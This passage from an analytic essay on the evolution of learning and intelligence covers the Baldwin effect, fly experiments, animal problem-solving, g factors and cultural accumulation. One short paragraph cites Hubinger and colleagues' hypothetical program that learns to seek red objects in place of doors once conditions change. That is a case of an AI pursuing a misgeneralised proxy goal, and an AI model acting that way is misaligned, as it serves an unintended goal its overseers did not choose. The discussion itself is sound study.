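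Successful organisms leave more offspring, so their genes spread. According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), the 0 genes disappear by about generation 20, after which about 55% of genes are 1 and 45% are still ?. Hinton and Nowlan never saw the population solve the problem without learning. They compare the search with learning to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

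Hinton and Nowlan explain the surviving question marks by saying that a few guesses are enough to set the last few switches. This is true of an organism with four question marks, which needs about 16 guesses and has a fitness of about 19.7. But when 45% of the switches are question marks, a typical organism has nine. It needs about 500 guesses and has an average fitness of only about 12, so it could still gain a lot from having fewer. The question marks probably survive partly because there is no mutation, so a 1 can't return to a position where every organism has a question mark.

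### How much did learning help?

The simulation became well known, and other writers used it to argue that learning had been essential to the evolution of mind and language. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, found that its main claim was wrong. Hinton and Nowlan had argued that without learning, mating would break up the good combination so often that an organism carrying it would leave fewer than one good offspring on average. Santos and colleagues calculated that in a large population such an organism would leave about two good offspring.

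They then ran the simulation 100 times with 1,000 organisms that couldn't learn. In 14 runs, the right combination took over within 150 generations. It often failed because chance had removed a necessary 1 gene from the population before the full combination appeared. Larger populations lose fewer genes this way, and with about 10,000 organisms success was almost certain. With 100,000, the combination took over in 28 generations on average, about as long as Hinton and Nowlan's learners took.

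Learning therefore reduced the number of organisms the search needed, but the search could also succeed without it. About 1,000 learners making up to 1,000 guesses each did about as well as 100,000 organisms that couldn't learn. That is up to a million guesses per generation, so an extra organism was worth about ten guesses. Hinton and Nowlan had claimed that a guess could be almost as useful as a new organism. Ten to one is well short of that, but a guess presumably takes much less than a tenth of the energy needed to produce and raise an organism.

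The advantage also depends on the numbers Hinton and Nowlan chose. With 20 genes, half of them question marks, 1,000 guesses are just about enough. If organisms have 30 genes and still make 1,000 guesses, even an extremely large population of learners needs over 1,000 generations.

*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* makes a different criticism, that random guessing isn't really learning. Hinton and Nowlan chose guessing for its simplicity and expected better methods to strengthen the effect. But better methods need partial progress to work with, and this problem offers none. Houghton adds that an animal can't learn its way from 5% of an eye to a whole one. The effect is more likely to matter for behaviour, where practice can supply what the genes don't specify.

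Evidence from real animals is limited. Santos and colleagues found no convincing case of the Baldwin effect in nature more than a century after Baldwin proposed it. In the laboratory, learning has sped up the evolution of fruit flies in some conditions and slowed it in others. Learning can slow evolution when it lets animals with poor instincts do as well as those with good ones, because selection then does little to favour good instincts.

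### Change between generations, regularity within a life

The good network in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation never changes, so the simulation doesn't explain why animals go on learning instead of evolving complete instincts. The usual explanation is that surroundings change, but change favours learning only if an animal can use its experience to predict the future. The behavioural ecologist David Stephens therefore distinguished change between generations from change within a life. In his theory, evolution favours learning when the best action differs between generations but is predictable enough within one life for past experience to be useful.

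Suppose an animal eats ten meals in its life, each time choosing between a red berry and a blue one. One colour is nourishing and the other worthless. An animal with a fixed instinct always eats red. A learner guesses at its first meal, then chooses whichever colour its last meal showed to be good.

| When the good colour changes | Good meals, instinct for red | Good meals, learner |
|---|---|---|
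| Never (always red) | 10 | 9.5 |
| At random between generations | 5 on average | 9.5 |
| At random before every meal | 5 on average | 5 on average |

Learning does better than instinct only in the middle row. In the first row, the learner loses half a meal on average finding out what the other animal knows by instinct. In the last row, learning gains nothing, so the learner does worse if having a brain that can learn has any drawback. Instinct also does better when red is good in more than 95% of generations, even if not in all of them.

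The allocation model leaves out this question of timing. It counts the kinds of environment but assumes the learner always has enough time and evidence to gain its x bits. Sixteen environments favour learning if each animal spends its life in one, but may not if the animal moves to another before it can learn anything.

Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report broad agreement that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial to the evolution of learning. They also warn that "change" means different things in different models. Comparing living species is a weak test of the theory, because nobody knows how reliable experience was for their ancestors.

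### Evolving learners in the laboratory

Fruit flies breed quickly enough for experimenters to control their surroundings over many generations. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) exposed populations for 51 generations to conditions meant to favour learning. Flies had to learn which egg-laying material contained bitter quinine, and still avoid that material several hours after the quinine was gone. The populations evolved to learn faster and remember better, but they became no better at telling the materials apart.

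This showed that selection could improve learning. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) investigated which conditions favour this improvement. They studied fruit flies and considered two possible outcomes, a better ability to learn and a stronger built-in preference.

In a later experiment, *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) asked why animals learn some associations more easily than others. They paired quinine with a colour or an odour over 40 generations of flies, and varied how reliable each kind of signal was. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), her university's news outlet, that some populations came to learn about odour better than colour and others the reverse, as the model had predicted. The experimenters had set the reliabilities themselves, so they knew how reliable each signal had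 been for the flies' ancestors.

Rats show a similar bias. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* describes how they easily associate illness with a taste but not with a light or a sound. Such a bias saves time where it fits the surroundings, because the animal has fewer possible causes to consider.

These results support the theory about reliability, but they count against treating learning as a single ability that works equally well everywhere. Selection improved the flies' learning about particular kinds of signal. If most evolved learning is like this, a learner suited to many environments will need more resources than one suited to a few, and the allocation model will overstate the advantage of learning in varied surroundings. It would help to know how far the flies' improved learning carried over to other problems. According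 to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, Dunlap's laboratory used some of its evolved populations to study that question and the drawbacks of learning, but lost them when it closed during the pandemic.

### What learning costs

Some of these drawbacks appear in insects. Fruit flies that are better able to learn tend to die sooner, even if they never use the ability, which suggests that the nerve tissue itself takes a lot of resources. Forming long-term memories is also linked to a shorter life and fewer eggs. Cabbage white butterflies that learn well have fewer eggs too. When experimenters bred flies to tolerate poor food as larvae or to age more slowly, the flies became worse at learning.

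Learning also takes time, during which an animal makes mistakes. In the berry example, the animal loses one meal by choosing wrongly. If the wrong berry were deadly, half of the learners would die at their first meal, and an instinct that was right in only 60% of generations would do better. Hubinger and colleagues expect a similar effect in machines, where a penalty on running time should favour responses worked out in advance over searching for a response to each new case.

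If these drawbacks cancel half of every bit the learner gains, the best x in the allocation model with N = 16 falls from 8 to 4, and the learner improves the total by 1 bit instead of 4. Varied surroundings still favour learning, but they have to be more varied before learning makes a large difference.

### Survival and its proxies

A learner needs a way to tell success from failure. Hinton and Nowlan point out that their organisms must recognise the good network when they find it, so this ability has to evolve before learning can help. An animal can't use the number of its descendants as a signal, because that number arrives too late and depends on too many other things. It has to use proxies, which are signals available during its life that were linked to reproduction in its ancestors' surroundings. Quinine's bitterness was one such proxy for the flies.

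*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains why it is hard to learn without proxies, using the example of a business whose only feedback is whether it eventually goes bankrupt. That outcome gives one bit of information about millions of decisions, and doesn't show which ones mattered. Natural selection gets similarly little information from an animal's life, and makes up for it slowly by comparing many animals. Proxies such as pain, hunger and taste give a learner much more frequent feedback about particular actions.

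The essay describes game-playing programs that combined both levels. Thirty programs played a capture-the-flag game and learned quickly from points awarded during each match. A program could collect points and still lose, so a slower process compared the programs by matches won. It used the results to replace the weaker programs with altered copies of the stronger ones and to adjust how much each kind of point counted.

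Pain may similarly be a signal that selection has made hard to ignore. People who can't feel it, including some with leprosy or diabetes, often injure themselves without noticing. Researchers once gave such patients gloves and socks that warned of heat and pressure, but they ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the researchers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. The essay concludes that pain has to be unpleasant and hard to override, because a learner that could turn it off would sometimes do so with fatal results. This theory is plausible, though chronic pain shows that the signal can persist when it is no longer useful.

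Proxies can also fail when surroundings change. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, it might skilfully find its way to the red objects instead. Humans also pursue goals that once tended to increase reproduction, but few value spreading their genes for its own sake, and some decide not to have children. Selection takes generations to change these goals, but people can transform their surroundings within one lifetime.

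This also affects how we measure a learner's strength. Someone who chooses not to have children and has a long, satisfying career scores near the bottom if the ordering is number of descendants, but may score very high by their own ordering. If food begins to harm an animal that is very good at finding it, the animal may still be just as strong by the ordering "food found". So to compare instinct with learning, we have to say whether we are judging the animal by its descendants or by the goals it pursues.

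## How animals meet unfamiliar problems

Yudkowsky argues that bees build only hives and beavers only dams, both by instinct, whereas humans can combine the two designs. He is right about humans, but animals rely less on fixed routines than this contrast suggests.

### How fixed is an instinct?

When experimenters played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, beavers piled sticks on the loudspeakers. In a stream, the sound of running water is a good sign of a leak, so a beaver that responds to it can close gaps in its dam without understanding water levels. When the sound comes from a loudspeaker, the beaver still works hard at building, even though there is no leak to close.

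Honeybees fit it less well, although their comb, usually a regular pattern of hexagons, looks like the product of a rigid routine. Smith and colleagues reported in 2021 that bees building in awkward spaces change the size and shape of cells where a regular pattern would not fit. In Flint's terms, the builders recover from a disturbance. These adjustments all serve comb building, so they show robustness within one domain but are little evidence of breadth.

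In 2017 Loukola and colleagues showed that bumblebees could learn to roll a small ball to a target for a reward. Wild bumblebees don't need to do this, so natural selection can't have given them a ready-made solution. The experimenters helped the bees a great deal by choosing a task that a bee's body can manage and rewarding success at once.

The best-known evidence that insects behave rigidly is an exaggerated story about a digger wasp. She drags her prey to the burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect. If someone moves the prey a short distance in the meantime, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and in popular versions she will do this for ever. The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story to its origins and found that the observations had always been mixed and that endless repetition was far from standard. The story still appears in the scientific literature.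 *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) states as fact that a wasp interrupted at any point must start again from the beginning. A second inspection also isn't obviously stupid, because something may have entered the burrow while the wasp was fetching her prey.

Even a truly automatic routine may be learned rather than instinctive. Burkart and colleagues distinguish "primary modules", which evolved for a particular problem, from "secondary modules", which an animal learns and then practises until they need no thought. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools immediately see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. Both kinds of module are fast and effortless, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching a skilled adult. Having young animals raised by another population or species is more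 informative, because if they grow up with their foster parents' habits, they must have learned them.

### Carnivores and a puzzle box

Experimenters can compare species by giving them all the same unfamiliar problem. Sarah Benson-Amram and her collaborators did this with 140 animals from 39 species in *Brain size predicts problem-solving ability in mammalian carnivores* (2016). They worked at nine zoos in the United States (Michigan State University, 2016). Each animal had 30 minutes to slide a bolt and open a box containing its favourite food (Scientific American, *Animals with Big Brains Are Better at Problem Solving*). Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to succeed.

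The researchers scaled the box to the size of the animal and took into account manual dexterity, which varies greatly between a raccoon and a cheetah. But they tested only 140 animals from 39 species, an average of fewer than four per species. If three of four bears opened the box and one of four hyenas did, the difference could easily be due to the individual animals rather than their species. The pattern across all 39 species is therefore much better evidence than any one species' rank.

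An animal can also open a box through persistence. Meerkats are good at such problems, but *In what sense are dogs special?* notes that the researchers who tested them doubted whether cognitive ability contributed much beyond persistence. In *Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality in innovative problem-solving*, 8 of 35 raccoons learned to open a box that had only one solution, and those that explored it in more varied ways on their first visit were more likely to succeed. Variety differs from persistence because an animal that bites, pushes and pulls is searching a larger set of actions than one that bites the same corner for half an hour. In *To pull or push?*, Szabó and Exnerová (2026) studied accuracy and persistence in four species of songbird faced with a lever.

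Persistence seriously confounds the comparison only if it is meant to show that large-brained animals succeed by reasoning. It matters less for measuring breadth, because breadth doesn't depend on the method an animal uses, and trying again is a fairly general method, though an inefficient one. Dexterity is a problem even for measuring breadth, because nimble paws help an animal open bolts and lids but not remember where food is.

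Social life may also affect success. The comparison of 39 species found no link between the two, but lions did better on a similar box than leopards and tigers, which are less social. *Big Cat Coalitions* points out that comparisons across many families can overlook differences within one. With only three species, though, any other difference between lions and the other two cats could also explain the result.

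The larger difficulty is that the study uses only one unfamiliar problem. A species that opens the box has gained some bits, but that doesn't show how it would deal with a new predator or a hard winter. The study can therefore support a link between brain size and this kind of problem-solving, but it can't measure breadth.

### Birds released in new regions

Birds released in a new place must find food, avoid unfamiliar predators, survive the weather and breed. Biologists compared 645 introductions of birds by people around the world, involving 195 species, and found that species with larger brains for their body mass were more likely to establish themselves. The comparison allowed for how much effort people had put into each introduction, since a hundred birds have a better chance than five. It also allowed for related species, and introductions to the same region, not being independent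 tests.

The biologists also counted published reports of innovative behaviour, such as a bird getting food in a new way. Large-brained species had more of these reports, and innovation seemed to explain their advantage better than non-cognitive factors did.

A species' arrival in a new region is closer to a test of breadth than a puzzle box is, but the result shows only whether the whole population survived. A species may fail because of one problem it can't solve, or succeed because the new region resembles its old one. A bird that already eats almost anything may also find food there without learning much, so its survival wouldn't show that it has a broad range of methods.

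The pattern holds in other groups, with exceptions. *Smart Moves* found that amphibians and reptiles with relatively large brains were also more successful after people moved them, in six of seven regions. In the seventh, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, possibly because a large brain uses a lot of energy, which is a drawback where food is scarce. *How to behave when marooned* found that brain size did not predict the ability to colonise islands among 40 species of crow and raven.

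Boldness could also help a newcomer. A bird species that moves into a city will have little time to feed if it flees from every passer-by. *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size* examined both explanations together and found that success in cities was related to brain size and to how much individuals of a species differed in their fear of people. A species with varied individuals may include a few bold enough to settle, so the population can adapt even if no single bird is flexible.

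It is also hard to know whether large brains evolved before or after species moved into variable surroundings. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, compared over 1,200 species and found larger brains for their body size where the growth of vegetation varied more over time. Their reconstruction of the birds' history is consistent with brains growing after species moved into seasonal regions, but species that already had large brains may have been better able to move there. The first explanation is about what variable surroundings select for, as in the theory of when learning is beneficial, and the second is about how animals with large brains cope with new places.

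Animals can also survive in such places without relatively large brains. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* gives the example of grouse, which stay all year in cold, variable habitats. Survival in a harsh place is therefore not proof of flexible behaviour.

### Self-control in 36 species

An old response often gets in the way of solving a new problem, so researchers have also compared how well animals can suppress such responses. In 2014 MacLean and colleagues published results for 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks, which are described in *The comparative science of “self-control”*. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the side. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, and the animal has to resist reaching straight for the food it can now see.

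In the other task, called A-not-B, an animal learns that food is always in one place, then watches the experimenter move it to another. Searching in the old place counts as an error. Species with larger brains in absolute terms did better on the two tasks. MacLean and colleagues also found that performance was related to the variety of a species' diet, but the size of its social groups predicted performance poorly.

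In the A-not-B task, the strength of a correct choice depends on the baseline. With three cups, an animal that chooses at random is right one time in three, so a correct choice has a strength of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If animals ignore the middle cup, which was never used, chance is one in two and the strength is 1 bit. If habit would send an animal without self-control to the old cup nine times in ten, that animal would choose correctly at most one time in ten, and a correct choice would have a strength of at least 3.3 bits.

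*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalysed the data against the first two of these baselines. Only monkeys and apes reliably scored above one in three on A-not-B. The link between brain size and self-control was significant among monkeys and apes but not among the other mammals. These results seriously weaken the claim that brain size predicts self-control in animals generally. They are weaker evidence that only monkeys and apes have any self-control, because the result for birds rests on just three averages. By the third baseline, an animal that scores no better than chance may also still have partly overcome a strong habit.

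*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that all three birds matched great apes on the cylinder task despite having far smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* found high self-control in a still smaller species. Parrots can wait unusually long for a better reward, so a low score on the cylinder task does not necessarily mean they lack self-control. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* considers whether the task is a poor measure.

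Diet isn't a simple predictor of self-control either. One theory predicts that species which have to wait or work for their food will have more self-control than those that can take it at once. But in *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, African grey parrots, which eat many kinds of food, did better at waiting than macaws that specialise in seeds and fruit that are hard to get. The study compared only four species, so the result is evidence against the theory but doesn't refute it.

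The comparisons also support different measures of the brain. Relative size predicted success among carnivores, while absolute size predicted self-control in the 36 species but doesn't explain the crows' success. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* suggests counting neurons in the cerebral cortex and similar areas, because crows have a great many in a small space. It also notes that carnivores with larger absolute brain size tended to do better at the puzzle box. Neuron counts may be the right measure, but a match with one of three measures is weaker evidence if researchers can choose the measure after seeing the results.

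### Is there one general ability?

A more direct approach is to give the same animals several different tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor called g, which typically accounts for about 40% of the differences in scores. Burkart and colleagues argue that many animals show the same pattern and that a general ability best explains it.

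Their strongest evidence comes from mice. In a typical study, 56 mice took five tests, which included learning a maze, telling odours apart and avoiding a shock. One factor accounted for 38% of the differences in their scores. Similar factors appeared in many later groups of mice, and training the animals' working memory raised their scores. Experimenters found that the factor did not reflect fear, general activity or sharper senses. It was linked to exploration, but drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their scores.

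The evidence from primates is less consistent. One study of 99 chimpanzees found a general factor that was partly inherited, while an earlier study of 106 chimpanzees and a similar number of children found none in either group. When researchers compared species instead of individuals, a single factor accounted for over 60% of the differences among 62 kinds of primate. But a study that pooled results from 99 individuals of seven species on 17 tasks found no such factor.

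These percentages are easy to misread. If n tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the main factor in the usual calculation (called the first principal component) accounts for

share of differences = [1 + (n − 1) × r] / n

| Number of tests | Unrelated tests (r = 0) | Weakly related (r = 0.2) | Closely related (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
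| 12 | 8% | 27% | 54% |

The 38% for mice therefore corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.2. This helps explain why a 2020 meta-analysis by Poirier and colleagues reached a less favourable verdict than Burkart and colleagues did. Poirier and colleagues looked directly at the correlations between tests, found them weak on average, and concluded that support for general intelligence in animals was limited. Both groups' numbers can be right, since weak correlations can produce a factor that sounds substantial.

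The problem is worse in small groups, where some scores will line up by chance. In a study of 16 New Zealand robins, one factor accounted for 34% of the differences in scores on six tests. With so few birds, six completely unrelated tests would typically produce a factor that accounts for about a third, so the percentage alone is no evidence of a general ability in robins.

The same question applies to the honeybee results. *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (2024) reanalysed other researchers' data on three learning tasks, which the bees performed with either colours or odours. One factor accounted for 46.8% of the differences in performance with colours and 52.3% with odours. By the formula above, these figures would mean average correlations of about 0.2 and 0.3. If the factor analysis was of a kind that counts only what the tasks share,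 the correlations would be closer to 0.5. Either way, three tasks are very few, and all of them involved learning about a reward. A hungrier bee might do better at all three without being better at dealing with an unfamiliar problem. The original researchers had only speculated about a general ability, and there is not yet much reason to go further.

### How separate abilities can look general

Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch, in a commentary published with the article by Burkart and colleagues, argue that even if the correlations are real, they don't show a general ability. Most mutations that affect a complicated system damage it, and many affect several parts of the brain at once. If a species had one module for navigation and a completely separate one for recognising smells, animals with more harmful mutations would tend to do worse at both tasks. The scores would be correlated even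 though neither module could do the other's task.

Differences between species can arise in a similar way. A species whose nerve cells conduct signals faster may get better at every skill, even if each skill depends on its own module. In another commentary, Ruben Arslan and colleagues note that human test scores also correlate with health and height. The correlation with height doesn't show that a general ability to solve problems makes people taller.

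Tests can also miss a general learning ability when animals have had different experiences. Suppose all members of a species can learn almost anything, but one grows up cracking nuts and another fishing for termites. Each will do best at its own speciality, so their scores on the two tasks may not be positively correlated. Burkart and colleagues therefore recommend testing animals with similar upbringings and avoiding tasks, such as tool use, that depend heavily on practice.

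Federica Amici, Josep Call and Filippo Aureli think that animals may have several abilities, such as working memory and inference, that each help with many kinds of problem. This view lies between one general ability and a collection of modules. It would allow a species considerable breadth without a single underlying factor, and it fits the uneven results for primates better than either extreme.

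All of these arguments are about g, which describes differences between individuals, not breadth. If every member of a species solved every test perfectly, there would be no differences to correlate and so no g, although the species would be extremely broad. Yudkowsky's analogy is that someone who wants to know how birds stay in the air learns little from asking why one pigeon flies slightly better than another. To measure breadth, we have to know which kinds of problem an animal can solve and how hard they are.

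### Predicting success without assuming it

Two imaginary species of finch are equally good at finding seeds, at 5 bits each, and learn equally quickly which new seeds are safe. Experimenters test both on four other kinds of problem: opening a lid, remembering a hiding place, avoiding a new predator and building a nest from strange material. The first species gains bits on only one of these, and the second on all four. Both species then arrive on an island where they have to get water in a way that is new to them. Since they are equally strong and fast at finding seeds, only the second species' greater breadth gives a reason to expect it to do better.

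That prediction is useful because it could turn out to be wrong. But suppose the experimenters skip the four tests and conclude that the second species has great breadth because it survived on the island. If they then explain its survival by its breadth, their reasoning is circular. They would have called the species narrow if it had died out, so no result could have counted against the explanation.

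Research on animal innovation comes close to this circular reasoning. *Behavioral flexibility* describes how researchers have used published anecdotes about birds finding food in new ways to measure a species' capacity to solve problems. Using that capacity to explain the same anecdotes would be circular. Using it to explain why birds survive in new regions is better, but the measure and the outcome are still closely related, since eating unfamiliar food is part of surviving in an unfamiliar place. The number of anecdotes also depends on how often people watch a species and what they find worth reporting.

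*Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* compares reports of innovation in the wild, corrected for how much research each species had received, with the success of captive songbirds at laboratory problems. Species known for new techniques did better in the laboratory, but species known for eating new foods did not. The innovations were counted without using the laboratory scores, so the first result is an independent check on whether technical innovation predicts problem-solving. The second suggests that willingness to try new foods reflects a varied diet more than an ability to solve problems. Studies that combine both kinds of report may therefore mistake a broad diet for broad ability.

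The link between brain size and success in new regions also isn't circular, since researchers can measure a brain without knowing how the species fared. But it doesn't measure breadth, because a large brain might help a bird through better memory, finer control of its movements or several separate skills, and we can't tell which from a population's survival.

High scores on the usual tests also predicted which mice would be better at working out an efficient way to search a complex maze, and at inferring by elimination what an unfamiliar object stood for. These problems were harder than the original tests and somewhat different in kind. But this only compares mice with one another, and better attention or health could explain success on both the original tests and the new problems.

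The contrast between beavers and humans shows why a stricter test is needed, in which an animal learns a solution in one domain and then has a chance to use it in another. Experimenters could then see whether the animals with high general scores are the ones that transfer solutions. Burkart and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2017 and found that nobody had run such a test on rodents or primates.

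## Human thought, alone and accumulated

A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but neither can do what the other does. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale, and as If Anyone Builds It points out, they did so without a special instinct for either. But no single person did this alone, since a submarine depends on metallurgy, pumps and mathematics that thousands of people worked out over centuries. Human breadth might come mainly from the brain each person is born with, or mainly from the knowledge people pass on to one another.

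### Shared subproblems or shared knowledge

Yudkowsky's case for the brain rests on the many things humans do better than chimpanzees. We sail ships, forge iron and prove theorems, though evolution did not prepare our ancestors for any of these. If each domain needed its own ability, one species acquiring all of them would be a remarkable coincidence. He concludes that the domains share deeper subproblems, and that humans improved in many domains at once by getting better at those subproblems.

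A ship's captain and a smith both have to break a long task into steps and smaller steps, and correct their movements as errors appear, though an ancient Greek would have seen little in common between them. If the human cortex is better at planning than the chimpanzee's, and the human cerebellum is better at correcting movements, people will be better at both trades, and at fighting with spears too. Yudkowsky calls this example heavily oversimplified, since humans and chimpanzees differ in many other ways.

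He also argues that people underestimate how much domains have in common. We can see that a ship differs from an anvil, but we can't see the mental work that goes into using them. Learning about the brain has already revealed hidden similarities, so he thinks we should expect to find more. This is a reasonable correction to first impressions, but it doesn't show how similar two particular domains are. Some people predicted that superhuman Go play would require general intelligence, and Yudkowsky accepts that they were wrong.

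Hanson gave more of the credit to shared knowledge in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about how quickly an AI could improve itself. He argued that much of the human advantage lies in content, the enormous stock of facts, tools and techniques that people share and add to. On this view, most smiths learned their skills from teachers, who had learned from their own teachers, and do not have an especially good general method for solving problems.

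The two explanations are hard to separate, because learning from other people is itself a subproblem that nearly every domain shares. A simple invented model shows how much it could matter. Suppose each generation makes d discoveries of its own and learns a share r of everything the previous generation knew. The stock of knowledge stops growing when each generation loses as much as it discovers, which happens at

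stock = d / (1 − r)

| Share passed on (r) | Stock with 10 discoveries per generation | Stock with 20 discoveries per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 100 | 200 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In this model, doubling inventiveness doubles the stock of knowledge, but raising the share passed on from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. A modest change in the brain that improved copying could therefore make a species far more knowledgeable. Yudkowsky could attribute the result to better brains and Hanson to accumulated content, and both would be right. The model leaves out the limited time each person has for learning and the fact that one discovery often leads to another.

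### Apes and small children

If humans are simply born better at everything, young children should outperform apes on most tasks before they have had much chance to learn from others. In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger and using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

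Children and chimpanzees each got about two thirds of the physical trials right, and orangutans got slightly fewer. On the social tasks, the children got about three quarters right, while chimpanzees and orangutans each got about one third. The difference was especially large when an experimenter demonstrated how to solve a problem. Most of the children copied the demonstration, while most of the apes tried something else.

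These results are evidence against a large general advantage at that age, and they fit the idea that humans are specialised for learning from one another. But a child's brain has many years of growth ahead. Older children and adults easily outperform chimpanzees on physical problems, and we can't determine from this experiment how much of that later advantage comes from a maturing brain and how much from teaching.

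Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair because the children dealt with adults of their own species while the apes dealt with humans. This is a serious problem for the social results. A fairer test would presumably raise the apes' scores, so the objection doesn't support the view that small children are already better at everything.

### Explorers who starved

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses lost European explorers to show how little an unaided human brain can do in an unfamiliar place. One case in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left England in 1845 to look for a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island. In April 1848, after about a year and a half in the ice, the 105 surviving men abandoned the ships and walked south, but all of them died.

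The Netsilik Inuit lived in the same region and raised children there. In winter they hunted seals at breathing holes in the sea ice. The hunter needs a dog that can smell the holes through the snow, a way to notice when a seal comes up, and a harpoon whose head comes off the shaft and stays in the animal. He also needs clothes that let him stand still for hours in extreme cold. His family needs a lamp that burns seal fat, because the island has no trees.

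A man who works out one of these things still goes hungry without the others, so trial and error gives him little sign that he is making progress. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms faced much the same problem, since 19 correct connections out of 20 were no better for them than none. The Inuit had built up the whole set over many generations, probably in places and seasons where the partial versions were useful.

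Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha, who lived there, ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers gathered and ground their own nardoo and ate plenty of it, but kept getting weaker. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The traditional preparation seems to remove much of the danger, but it involves extra steps that someone who only wants flour has no obvious reason to take.

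Lack of knowledge may not be the whole explanation. Franklin's men were ill, and over a hundred of them were travelling together in country where the Netsilik moved in small groups. Starting in 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island with six companions. He learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel, and his party did not starve. That supports Henrich's explanation, although a smaller party also needs less food.

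In these cases the explorers and the local people had the same kind of brain, so comparing them can show how much knowledge contributes but not how much the brain does. The brain matters too, because a chimpanzee with Amundsen's teachers would not have learned to sew a fur coat.

### A wheel that improved without a theory

The nardoo preparation raises the possibility that a technique can improve even if nobody understands why it works. An experiment in France, published in 2019, tested this with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that a participant could place in any of 12 positions, giving 12^4 = 20,736 possible arrangements. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where its centre of mass was at the start.

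The experimenters organised 70 students into 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Average speed rose from about 124 metres per hour at the end of the first student's turn to about 146 at the end of the fifth's. The maximum was about 154, so the later students closed roughly 70% of the gap.

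Each student then predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last averaged 4.5, so the students' understanding had not improved even though the technique had improved considerably.

Another 14 chains also passed on written theories of how the wheel worked, and their wheels improved at about the same rate as those of the chains without theories. Culture can pass on gaps in understanding along with good designs. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors, while 32 received one that covered a single factor. Those 32 came to understand that factor better and the other one worse, partly because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

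The students still understood something, since guessing among three answers per question would average only 3.3 correct out of ten. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes Olivier Morin, a researcher not involved in the experiment, as saying that imperfect causal understanding is still understanding. He noted that the students avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. The experimenters agree that reasoning plays some part.

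The experiment is better evidence about strength than about breadth. Keeping the faster of two wheels and changing it slightly can produce a very good wheel, but a list of weight positions doesn't help someone design a pump. A correct theory of why weights near the axle help would also apply to flywheels and spinning skaters. A society can make a lot of progress in one domain by accumulating improvements it doesn't understand, but understanding makes it much easier to apply what people have learned to other domains.

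### What a player brings to a new game

People solving an unfamiliar problem alone still use a great deal of earlier knowledge. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by changing a game's appearance but not its structure. In a simple game with no instructions, 40 people took just under a minute on average, or about 3,000 inputs, to reach the goal. When the experimenters replaced the pictures with meaningless textures, another 40 people needed 2 minutes and about 6,500 inputs. A learning program without prior knowledge of the world needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

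The main experiment used a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding enemies and spikes. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| What the experimenters changed | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
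| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders all look different, and textures fill the empty space | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues to objects and surfaces are missing | 20 minutes | 40 |

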